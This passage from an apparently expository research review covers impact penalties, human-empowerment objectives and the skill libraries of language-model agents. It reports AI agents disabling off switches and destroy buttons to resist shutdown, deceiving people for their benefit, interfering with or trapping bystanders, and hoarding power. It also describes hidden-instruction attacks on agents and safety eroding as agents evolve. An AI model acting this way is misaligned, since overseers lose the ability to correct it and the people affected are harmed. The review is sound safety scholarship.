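When γ is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.38 for an action that lengthens the journey from 3 steps to 10, and zero for one that shortens it to 1.

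| Objective | The agent becomes able to do more | The agent becomes able to do less |
|---|---|---|
| Repertoire score | Score rises | Score falls |
| Relative reachability | No change | Score falls |
| AUP | Score falls | Score falls |

AUP therefore penalizes losses in what the agent could achieve, as a repertoire objective does, but it also penalizes gains, which a repertoire objective rewards. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because people must be able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown could achieve much more than if it did nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

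In one small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal but would be shut down unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. The AUP agent allowed the shutdown and gave up the reward. Agents using relative reachability or a version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch. AUP also passed four other tests, including one about not pushing a crate into a corner and one about not bumping into a person.

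AUP passed the shutdown test only when the agent used a model to look several steps ahead. Suppose the single auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step. The agent can collect 1/(1 − γ) if it disables the switch now, and γ/(1 − γ) if it does nothing now and disables the switch next step, a difference of only 1. If disabling the switch were instead compared with an actual shutdown, the difference would be 250 at the researchers' γ of 0.996. An agent that compares only the next action can therefore gain a lot of power through a series of steps, with a very small penalty for each.

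Turner and colleagues used random rewards as the auxiliary goals, so the designer didn't have to name the crate, the person or the switch. As few as five of these goals were enough to prevent side effects. This is the strongest answer so far to the problem of unforeseen hazards, but the worlds were tiny. In a large world, losing one important file might not affect any of the random goals. Turner and colleagues speculate that goals somewhat related to the task would work there, but the designer would need some idea of what matters to choose them.

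AUP is also difficult to combine with a repertoire objective. If both cover the same abilities, the agent receives both a reward and a penalty for picking up a key. It leaves the key alone if the penalty is larger, but still collects every key it can if the penalty is smaller. The penalty makes more sense alongside a task reward, because the agent can then gain abilities when the task reward outweighs the penalty.

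A designer may still be able to use both, by rewarding effective empowerment, meaning the influence the agent's skills actually exert, and using AUP to discourage moves to more powerful positions. AUP's values are calculated as if the agent already knew the best way to pursue each auxiliary goal, so in principle AUP doesn't penalize the agent merely for becoming more skilled. A robot could then learn many ways of using the tools it was given but lose reward for taking the key to the tool store. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

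### Protecting future tasks without interference

Krakovna and colleagues protected the vase and the box with the future-task bonus, which discourages damage without penalising gains in ability. But the bonus also encourages interference, because the agent gains from stopping people from doing things that would reduce its options.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who eats it. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can't use it in any future task. In every episode, the agent with the bonus took a longer route to its goal to push the dish off the belt. With only a task reward, it never touched the dish.

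An agent can have reason to interfere even when it has little to protect. Krakovna and colleagues describe a world with two states that changes irreversibly from the first to the second if the agent does nothing. The agent prefers to block this change unless future tasks in the second state are more than 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks in the first. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100 times.

Their solution is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. In a deterministic world, if the real agent needs *n* steps to reach a future goal and the imaginary one needs *n*′, the real agent gets credit for

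min(γ<sup>n</sup>, γ<sup>n′</sup>)

The agent gets no credit for saving the sushi, because the imaginary agent used as the baseline would have lost it. It also gets no extra credit for holding a key that makes a goal quicker to reach. The baseline therefore removes the reward for gaining power and keeps the penalty for losing options, as relative reachability does.

The baseline eliminated interference in the restaurant with exact calculations, and reduced it from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode when a neural network estimated the bonus. But in a harder puzzle where the agent could trap three boxes while collecting coins, it still trapped about one per episode with the estimated bonus, compared with three without a bonus. Krakovna and colleagues' proof that the baseline prevents interference also applies only to deterministic worlds.

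This method treats every state as a possible future goal, so the designer doesn't have to list hazards. But the designer still has to say what would have happened by default, which is sometimes unclear, as when a robot is carrying one end of a piano and can't safely do nothing.

The comparison can start from the beginning of the episode or be renewed at every step, and each choice has a drawback. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. When they compared the outcome with one where the agent had never acted, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without its intervention. Renewing the comparison at every step prevented this.

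Krakovna and colleagues give an example where renewing the comparison causes damage. An agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so under a renewed comparison the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A comparison with the start of the episode would give it a reason to do so.

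### Setting the strength of the penalty

A designer also has to choose λ, and the right value is hard to know in advance. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent does something useful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically while the agent is working. They replace AUP's auxiliary goals with a set of overseers, which can be small language models, safety rules or anything else that gives an action a number. If q<sub>i</sub> is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

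U(s, a) − λ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> |q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − q<sub>i</sub>(s, a₀)|

U is the agent's own score for the action, so in principle it could be a repertoire score. After each action, someone or something reports a loss ℓ<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1, and the weight changes:

λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>t</sub> − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α at 5% and η at 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless actions cancel one violation.

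Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the agent is safe when λ is large enough. They tested the method on a modified set of programming tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. Violation rates closely matched the chosen targets in both tests.

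This is a better basis for choosing λ than trial and error, and the designer doesn't need to know which hazards will arise. But at least one overseer must score a harmful action differently from the baseline, or the penalty is zero at any λ. Someone must also notice the harm afterwards, because the rule treats an undetected violation as a harmless action and relaxes the penalty.

The guarantee covers only an average, so several violations can still occur in a row. After 100 harmless actions in the example, λ has fallen by 5, and it would take about five consecutive violations to bring it back. The rule as stated also lets λ fall below zero, where the agent would gain by departing from the cautious baseline, so a designer should stop λ at zero. That would not weaken the guarantee, because it could only make the agent more cautious.

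A target above zero is reasonable for mistakes that people can undo. For an action such as deleting a company's only backups, Overman and Bayati's rule would respond after the damage was done. A designer could set α to zero for such cases, but λ would then rise with every reported loss and never fall. After enough mistakes, the agent might take only the baseline action.

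## Rewarding the growth of people's options instead of the agent's

Penalties, baselines and forbidden states all restrain an agent that gains from having options. A designer could instead score the agent on the options of the people around it, and not on its own. In the building with twelve locked rooms and a single key, a robot scored on the rooms it could reach had a reason to keep the key. If it were scored on the rooms the caretaker could reach, it would hand over the key or prop the door open.

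### Cannell's argument

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that a safe AI system only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of what they value. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with almost any final goal. A system that gives people more health, money, knowledge and influence will therefore help them whatever they want. Cannell considers this safer than learning people's values directly, because values change over time and errors in a model of them accumulate.

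According to Cannell, at least one of these statements must be true:

- In realistic worlds, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking power.
- Estimating empowerment and pursuing it is no use to a highly capable AI system.
- Such a system will not learn models of itself and of other agents.
- A selfish system and an altruistic one differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

Cannell thinks there is strong evidence that agents converge on seeking power. He says it would be good news if they didn't, presumably because selfish systems would then be less dangerous. If they do converge, an estimate of power will be useful for planning. A system that understands the world well must also represent itself and the people in it, so the methods that would make it seek power for itself could make it seek power for us.

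Cannell accepts that the similarity between the two designs doesn't make alignment automatic. The system still has to identify the right people in its model of the world and keep track of them as they change. Cannell also notes that a system built to empower a few particular people might try to end human reproduction.

The argument also depends on instrumental convergence. Thorstad's doubts about it eased the worry that agents would seek power for themselves, but they weaken the case for this proposal. If power isn't much use for most goals, giving people more of it may not help them.

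### What people want besides options

One reply to Cannell objects that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. Evolution may have made us like fun because having fun helped our ancestors gain power, but that doesn't make fun a means to power for us. A system that valued only our power would have us accumulate resources and never spend them. It might also spend a day making someone hungrier for power if that person would then acquire more of it for the rest of their life.

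The problem arises whenever someone makes a choice. A diner choosing from 16 dishes has 4 bits of choice before ordering and none afterward, so an assistant scored on the diner's options would score highest if the diner never ordered. Another commenter points to an experiment in which Du and colleagues tested a computer co-pilot in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. When the researchers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go.

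Cannell replies that the game is too short. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve the most options. This is a good answer to the pilot example, but it doesn't address the diner example. Cannell concedes that empowerment represents only the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title includes "almost", and suggests learning their values directly for the short term. That would give up part of the proposal's main advantage, since designers would again have to infer what people want, and also decide where the short term ends.

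The commenter JenniferRM asks what such a system would do if someone wanted to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell answers that it would not want them to give up, and considers this an advantage because most suicidal people would prefer an end to their suffering. JenniferRM replies that people who must negotiate with a system to reduce their own options no longer control it. The objection also applies to ordinary commitments, such as giving money away or having a child.

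### Training an assistant without guessing goals

Researchers have trained assistants of this kind in simple worlds. The usual approach is to infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then pursue it, which can do harm if the inference is wrong. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead reward the assistant for increasing

Σ γ<sup>t</sup> I(A<sub>H</sub>; S₊ | s<sub>t</sub>)

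where A<sub>H</sub> is the person's action at step *t* and S₊ is the state at a random later moment. This is effective empowerment again, but the person's instead of the assistant's.

The assistant learns from records of itself and the person acting together. One network estimates how likely each later state is, given what the person just did, and another makes the same estimate without that information. The reward is the logarithm of the first estimate divided by the second. Suppose soup is ready ten steps later 80% of the time after the person's latest action, and 20% of the time on average. When the soup is ready, the assistant receives a reward of log₂ 4, or 2 bits, without knowing whether the person wanted soup.

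Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant carries ingredients and dishes for a simulated person. The table gives the game's average reward, which the assistant never saw.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Inferring the person's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
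| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Their assistant did best in all three kitchens. In one, it learned to wait until the person had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. But the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than a random one in two kitchens and only slightly better in the third. We can therefore learn little from the results about how the method would compare with a good way of inferring goals. The person was also simulated by a program trained to imitate recorded play.

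Myers and colleagues also prove that higher effective empowerment raises the average reward the person is guaranteed, if the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and the horizon is long enough. The guarantee grows with the square root of empowerment, so quadrupling empowerment only doubles it. Evenly spread goals are a strong assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that the objective can conflict with what someone wants. For example, having a child limits where a couple can travel on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from becoming parents.

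Effective empowerment depends on what people actually do, so a fixed habit adds zero bits. An assistant would get no credit for protecting someone's daily dose of medicine, no matter how much they needed it.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of a person's code is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. If every word were 95% likely and the threshold were 50%, the assistant would write 13 words. This leaves the decisions that are hard to predict to the person. That seems sensible, although a predictable line, such as a default setting that makes files public, can still matter a great deal.

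### Counting the goals a person could attain

A person's influence can be large and useless, as it was with the seven disconnected switches. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid this by counting goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, V(g) is the probability that they would attain it if they tried. Their power is

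W = log₂ Σ<sub>g</sub> V(g)<sup>ζ</sup>

If the person can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty, W is log₂ *k*. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, usually 2, to give more weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit, while someone who has a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their habits and mistakes. In this model, people also expect the worst from the robot unless it has made a commitment. The robot therefore gains by labelling its buttons, because a person who knows what each button does is more likely to get what they want. It also gains by checking instructions. In one example, where a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before it acts.

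Allowing for people's mistakes also limits how many options the robot offers, though perhaps not enough. Heitzig and Potham derive a formula for the number of options that maximizes the robot's score. For a person of middling accuracy (a rationality setting of 3), that number is about 19, and the person would pick the option they wanted only 53% of the time. With five options they would succeed 83% of the time, but the robot's score would be lower.

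The measure also depends on the list of possible goals. If every arrangement of the disconnected switches counted as a goal, the switches would look valuable again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, mention that an agent with this kind of objective can game the choice of its goals. They do not claim that any measure they compare is a safe objective by itself.

### Adding up people, time and risk

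A robot usually affects several people, and adding up their bits would let it take everything from one person if another gained more. Heitzig and Potham therefore give each person an effective number of options, X = 2<sup>W</sup>, and score each moment as

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)<sup>η</sup>

with η (eta) slightly above 1. Suppose Ann and Ben have two options each, so the sum in brackets is 1. If the robot leaves Ann with one option and gives Ben a million, the sum rises to just over 1 and the score falls. No gain for Ben could make up for Ann's last real choice. Trades are easier between people who have plenty. If both had 100 options, the robot could take one from Ann as long as it gave Ben two.

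The robot maximises the discounted sum of U over the future. If it considered only the present, it could give people many options today that left them with none tomorrow. Setting η above 1 also discourages it from making everyone worse off now so that everyone can be better off later.

The form of the score makes the robot very cautious about gambles. Suppose a person has 1,000 options, and a risky project would either double them permanently or leave the person with one. An agent scored on the person's bits would accept up to a 9% chance of the bad outcome. Heitzig and Potham's robot would accept at most about a 1 in 3,700 chance with η at 1.1, the value in their experiment.

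They also maximise the score only softly, so the robot usually picks the best action but sometimes a worse one. If Q(a) is the expected total after action *a*, which is always negative, the robot chooses *a* with probability proportional to (−Q(a))<sup>−β</sup>. At β = 5, it chooses an action with a total of −1 over one with −2 about 97% of the time. Soft maximisation lets the robot explore and improve its model of the world. It is also a precaution in case the measure leaves out some important part of power, which full maximisation might drive to an extreme.

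But soft maximisation can also be dangerous. Heitzig and Potham point out that if the robot holds a switch that would destroy the world, soft maximisation gives it some chance of flipping the switch. They suggest that the robot should plan as if it were likely to make mistakes, then act more precisely than the plan assumes.

They give several reasons to think this is safer than maximising a utility function directly. People's goals change, and their behaviour doesn't reveal them with certainty, so a robot that pursues its best guess may pursue the wrong ones. The robot they propose doesn't guess people's goals. Its score is also based on probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so no one person's enormous utility can outweigh everyone else's. Finally, disempowering people directly lowers the score, whereas a utility function may leave that harm out.

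These are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes about goals, but there is little experimental evidence. In a small grid world, a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. Heitzig and Potham call their assessment cautious and ask for independent attempts to break the approach. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives more of the formula from explicit principles, but still treats the idea that such a system could be both safe and useful as a working hypothesis.

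The measure doesn't settle the objection about commitments either. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has about 100 options and the robot looks far ahead, it provides the pill only if the chance that they will take it at any step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that caution, but the robot would also apply it to other irreversible choices, in proportion to how many options they closed off.

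### When helping one person blocks another

An assistant that serves only one person may harm others, even if nobody is competing. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this in small grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal square that both could occupy at once. The assistant saw neither reward and learned only to increase the user's options. The researchers measured these options in four ways, including an estimate of empowerment and a count of the squares the user could reach.

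In one world, a box trapped the user in a corner beside a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push the box into the hallway, which freed the user and shut the bystander in. It would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another world, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and did so more often as training went on. The bystander lost influence and reward in all four example worlds, under all four measures.

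Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway world by moving the goals and the key. The assistant trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box. All 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, in a layout the researchers had designed with a bottleneck, so the result is less general than it sounds. The experiment shows that the harm doesn't depend on a conflict between people's goals, but it doesn't measure how often the harm would happen in a real building.

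Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment largely solved the problem for the bystander, whose influence rose in 52% of those 106 versions and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them. Yang and colleagues see this as a serious drawback, since the assistant's main job is to help the user.

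An agent that maximizes a simple sum can still sacrifice someone. If the user went from 2 bits to 6 while the bystander went from 2 to 0, the sum would rise from 4 to 6. Heitzig and Potham's score would fall, because the bystander would have no choices left. Their formula seems a better starting point for a home or a hospital, but it works only if the designer includes everyone the robot might affect. A designer could also leave people out deliberately. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of their objective would produce an agent that reduces an opponent's influence.

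### Whether the agent still has a reason to gain power

Rewarding an agent for increasing people's options removes its reason to want power as an end in itself, but it still has reason to want power as a means of helping people. Cannell argues that altruistic agents would also seek power for themselves at first, because a system with more knowledge and resources can do more for people. Such an agent might therefore behave just like a selfish one for a long time. Cannell considers this bad news, because people couldn't tell altruistic and selfish agents apart by what they said or did, and suggests testing agents in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings.

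Heitzig and Potham describe how such an agent could end up with more power than the people it serves. A robot opens a series of boxes of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the readable ones at once and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay opening the next box. If each box holds ten switches and four are readable, then after ten boxes the people have 40 switches and the robot has 60. The robot would also flip the switches it kept if that were the only way to open the next box.

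An agent rewarded for its own options would have kept all 100, so rewarding it for people's options instead clearly helps. This helps most when the agent can hand its power over and people can use it, and much less when only the agent can use the power, as with a discovery that no person understands. A very capable system might have a lot of power that only it can use.

Shutdown follows the same pattern. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power with the robot's help and 2 bits without it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot scored on those bits loses 100 bits if someone shuts it down permanently, a third of what the earlier robot lost with 3 bits of its own. If the person could manage equally well without the robot, the robot would lose nothing. The agent therefore resists shutdown only as far as it believes people need it.

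But a useful agent may believe that people need it very much. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It has a reason to enable each button, because a working button gives the person an extra option. In their example, the person has 100 options with the robot's help. When the chance that the person will destroy the robot is 0.1% at each opportunity, it enables the destroy button only if the person would still have at least about 92 options without the robot. In most cases it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. The robot may also deceive people for their own benefit. In another example, it gives two people false beliefs about each other, because both are then more likely to cooperate and reach their goals.

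There is also no point at which people have enough options, so an agent that serves them has an endless task, like the robot that kept a warehouse running. Heitzig and Potham's robot compares actions by the ratio of their totals, so doubling everyone's options from 1,000 to 2,000 attracts it as strongly as doubling them from one to two, even though its score can never rise above zero. An agent of this kind has less reason to accumulate power than one scored on its own options, but more reason than one with a small task it can finish.

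Heitzig and Potham suggest making people less dependent on the robot by having it plan as if there were always a small chance that it would start acting at random or trying to reduce people's power. It would then treat every switch it kept as a danger to the people it serves, and a working destroy button as protection for them.

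## Judging language-model agents that build up their own skills

Many agents built on large language models now gain new skills as they work, usually without any training score for their own influence or other people's. They write a procedure for a task, save it if it worked, and reuse it later. These saved procedures form a skill library, which expands what an agent can do without changing the model's parameters.

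### How a skill library grows

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an early example, a Minecraft agent of the same name that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agent works in a loop. GPT-4 first proposes a task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures. The prompt gives it the overall goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible" and adds that the next task shouldn't be too hard. GPT-4 then writes a short program for the task, and the agent runs it. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and the game's feedback, for example that the agent needs two more planks, and tries again. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

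When the second copy approves, the agent saves the program with a description of what it does. For each new task, the agent looks up the five saved programs that seem most relevant and can use them as parts of new programs.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. The library made little difference to simple jobs such as making stone tools, but it helped with harder ones. One run in three produced a diamond tool with the library, and none did without it. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to another agent, AutoGPT, which then succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts at four new tasks, after failing every attempt without it. Abilities can therefore be copied from one agent to another as files, so switching off the agent that learned them doesn't remove them.

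Voyager is only a loose example of a repertoire objective, because its goal was an instruction and nobody trained GPT-4 to maximise the number of things it could do. The instruction is also closer to novelty than to empowerment, because it directs the agent towards things it hasn't yet found, although the library keeps old abilities available. Voyager saved a program if it completed the task, so it could have saved one that got iron by emptying another player's chest.

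A saved program doesn't give the agent any action it previously lacked. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent with nine basic tools and notes that one of them, which runs code, could in theory replace the other eight. The agent could always have written the procedures in its library from scratch. The library therefore increases the agent's actual influence but leaves its maximum possible influence roughly unchanged. A safety review of the agent's permissions alone would find no change as the library grew.

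### Agents that look for skills and agents that pick them up

Some agents, like Voyager, look for things to learn. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a more recent one, a language-model agent that invents play tasks for a robot, guided by a curiosity reward that favours new tasks it can complete about half the time.

Other agents pick up skills as a by-product of their work. The agent in *SkillAny* (2026) starts with an empty skill library, is given a series of web tasks, and may add skills after each one. It has no reason to take on a task for the sake of the skill. Some systems do both. GenericAgent, for example, saves procedures from the jobs people give it and can also explore on its own when idle.

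Most of the evidence about harm comes from agents whose skill libraries grow as a by-product. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for operating websites and desktop software that expands its library deliberately. The agent compares its library with a list of nine kinds of ability, such as creating, searching, sorting and deleting, and a language model proposes practice tasks to fill the gaps. This is close to a repertoire objective and shows one of the risks, which is that the agent will practise deleting things simply because it hasn't learned to yet. It should therefore practise on copies.

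After each attempt, the agent records what worked, what failed and any sign that it was about to break a safety policy. It turns these warning signs into "risk guards", conditions that must hold before it uses the skill again. For example, it may have to confirm that a user has agreed before submitting their data.

Chen and colleagues compared SkillHarness with two earlier methods that lack these guards, and checked the saved skills by hand against the safety policies of a set of web tasks. ASI, which learns from tasks people set, saved 16 skills, 12 of them unsafe. SkillWeaver, which proposes its own tasks, saved 39, of which 17 were unsafe. SkillHarness saved 46, of which one was unsafe. SkillWeaver saved more unsafe skills than ASI, but they made up a smaller share of its library. The two methods also differ in much more than who chose the tasks.

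Chen and colleagues also ran SkillHarness both ways. The table shows, in percentage points, how each method changed an agent's results compared with having no library. The attacks were instructions an outsider had hidden in material the agent was reading.

| Method | Who chose the practice tasks | Tasks completed within policy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | People | +3.3 | +47.5 |
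| SkillWeaver | The agent | −3.3 | −7.2 |
| SkillHarness | People | +17.1 | −17.5 |
| SkillHarness | The agent | +14.9 | −15.5 |

ASI and SkillWeaver each did better on one of these measures and worse on the other. SkillHarness had similar results whether people or the agent chose the practice tasks. When Chen and colleagues removed the guards and the other limits on when a skill applies, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. This is weak evidence, from one system, that who chooses the tasks matters less than what the agent checks before saving and reusing a skill.

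When the agent chose its own practice, it often learned skills that were too narrow and complicated to help with later tasks. A breadth-seeking agent's library may therefore include abilities that nobody needs but that could still do harm.

### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's efforts to improve itself have unintended, harmful results. They tested agents that retrained their own models, accumulated memories, made tools or reorganised their workflows.

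Memory produced one of the largest effects. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for risky code. With its own notes in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model itself had not changed, and nobody had given it harmful examples to learn from.

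The test of tool-making used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could make a tool for it. The second was similar but needed more care, such as unpacking an archive that might be malicious. Agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models, and in 56% with the best model. Sometimes the tool had a security flaw, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check when using it. In another example, an agent made a tool for finding personal details in customer records and then used it on medical records, where it missed ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

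These agents were working on tasks rather than trying to broaden their abilities, and they reused what had worked before without checking whether it suited the new situation. An agent that sought broader abilities would probably make the same mistake, and it would have more abilities to misapply.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that chose what to learn. In a system called Absolute Zero, one model invents coding problems of a suitable difficulty and then solves them. Its safety declined gradually over 200 steps of training, even though the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Of their tests, this is the closest to a repertoire objective. But they did not train the same model for equally long on problems chosen by people, so we can't tell whether inventing the problems caused the decline or any further training would have.

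Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training for one Absolute Zero model raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to about 62.8%, still below its original rate.

### When a harmful procedure outlasts the request

In the coding test, the harmful requests came after the agent had built up its memory. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, asked whether harm could persist after the harmful requests stopped. They wrote 525 tasks, in 25 sequences of 21. In each sequence, the agent alternated between sets of three harmful tasks and sets of three related harmless ones until it had done nine of each, then did three more harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything but the skill library between tasks, so any lasting change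 had to come through the library.

Mao and colleagues deliberately exposed the agent to the nine tasks that would cause damage if it carried them out, and assumed that an attacker had supplied them. The danger is that the agent saves a useful procedure with the harmful step still in it, and later follows the whole procedure when somebody makes an innocent request.

They tested 21 combinations of four agents and six ways of updating a library, all with the same underlying language model. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of the new session's tasks. With one updating method, an agent saved very general unsafe skills but never retrieved them, so they did no harm. Counting the unsafe skills in a library is therefore not enough to tell how dangerous the library is.

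When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Their main result therefore concerns how harm persists once introduced, and is weak evidence of how often it would arise in ordinary use. But a small amount of exposure may be enough to cause harm. In a further test of two combinations, the first three harmful tasks raised the rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. The 16.0% starting rate is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average, so these figures show the pattern more reliably than the size of the risk.

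Mao and colleagues then developed SafeEvolve, which adds checks when the agent saves a skill and when it retrieves one. They tested it on one agent, OpenClaw, with two updating methods. Before the agent saves a skill, one component looks for unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them. For each later task, the agent ranks the available skills by usefulness minus risk, and it retires skills that have repeatedly led to harm. Grillotti and colleagues' walking robot similarly kept unsafe states out of its store of skills.

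| Protection | Harm in the new session | Useful work completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Checks for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing security tool | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with extra checks for usefulness | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The checks clearly helped, but the table as a whole is less favourable to SafeEvolve than the drop in harmful results from 21.3% to 4.0%. Checking only whether skills were useful removed most of the harm and greatly increased useful work, presumably because many unsafe skills were also poor ones. Out of 150 tasks each, SafeEvolve had 6 harmful results (4.0%) and SecureClaw had 7 (4.7%). SecureClaw's agents completed much more useful work.

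None of these protections reduced harmful work much while the harmful tasks were still arriving. The agent completed about 70% of them with no protection and about 66% with SafeEvolve. The same agent with no evolving library completed 44%, so learning from experience had made it better at harmful work as well as useful work.

### Harmless skills in harmful hands

An agent can become more dangerous even if every skill in its library is harmless. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents procedures that came only from harmless work. They tested five language models on three sets of tasks covering online services, computer use and household chores. These skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. The share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action also rose by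 10.3 points, with increases for every model on every set of tasks.

In one example, a person asks a household agent to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognises the danger and refuses. With general instructions for using appliances, it still recognises the danger but puts the phone in and turns the microwave on.

Counting only completed harm would have missed much of this change. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, and the agent never achieved the harmful goal in 24 of those 50. Of the 165 runs that were unsafe without skills, 11 became safe. When Zhang and colleagues improved the skills using feedback from harmless tasks alone, the rate of unsafe action rose by a further 4.9 percentage points.

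This is consistent with Mao and colleagues' finding that harmless exposure led to little harm. They measured harm on harmless later tasks, while Zhang and colleagues measured how agents responded to harmful requests. A library of harmless skills seems unlikely to cause harm in ordinary tasks, but it can make an agent more willing or able to help with harmful requests.

The agent also acted unsafely more often when the skills it received were relevant to the request. The rate of unsafe action was 53.4% with matching skills, 43.4% with random skills from the same library, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. A broader library is more likely to contain a match for any given request, including a harmful one. An agent that tries to learn many skills may therefore be easier to misuse than one with a few skills for a single job, even if neither seeks power. But an agent that does many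 different tasks for people could end up with an equally broad library.

### Whether a fixed reward makes an agent predictable

These experiments don't establish that seeking breadth makes an agent more dangerous than learning from assigned tasks. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues give a more general reason to expect that it would in *Position* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that a fixed reward helps us predict an agent's behaviour, because we can expect high-reward behaviour to be more likely than low-reward behaviour. We have no such basis for predicting open-ended systems, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal.

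They take their definition of open-endedness from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Suppose an observer watches what a system produces until time *t* and then tries to predict what it will produce at a later time *T*. If ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the observer's expected error, the system is open-ended when it meets two conditions:

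- It is novel, meaning that for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later time *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- It is learnable, meaning that ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

The first condition means that if an observer stops watching the system, there will always be later behaviour that is harder to predict. The second means that watching for longer improves the observer's predictions. Sheth and colleagues conclude that a safety assessment of such a system can go out of date, because behaviour that seemed acceptable in testing is weak evidence of what the system will do later.

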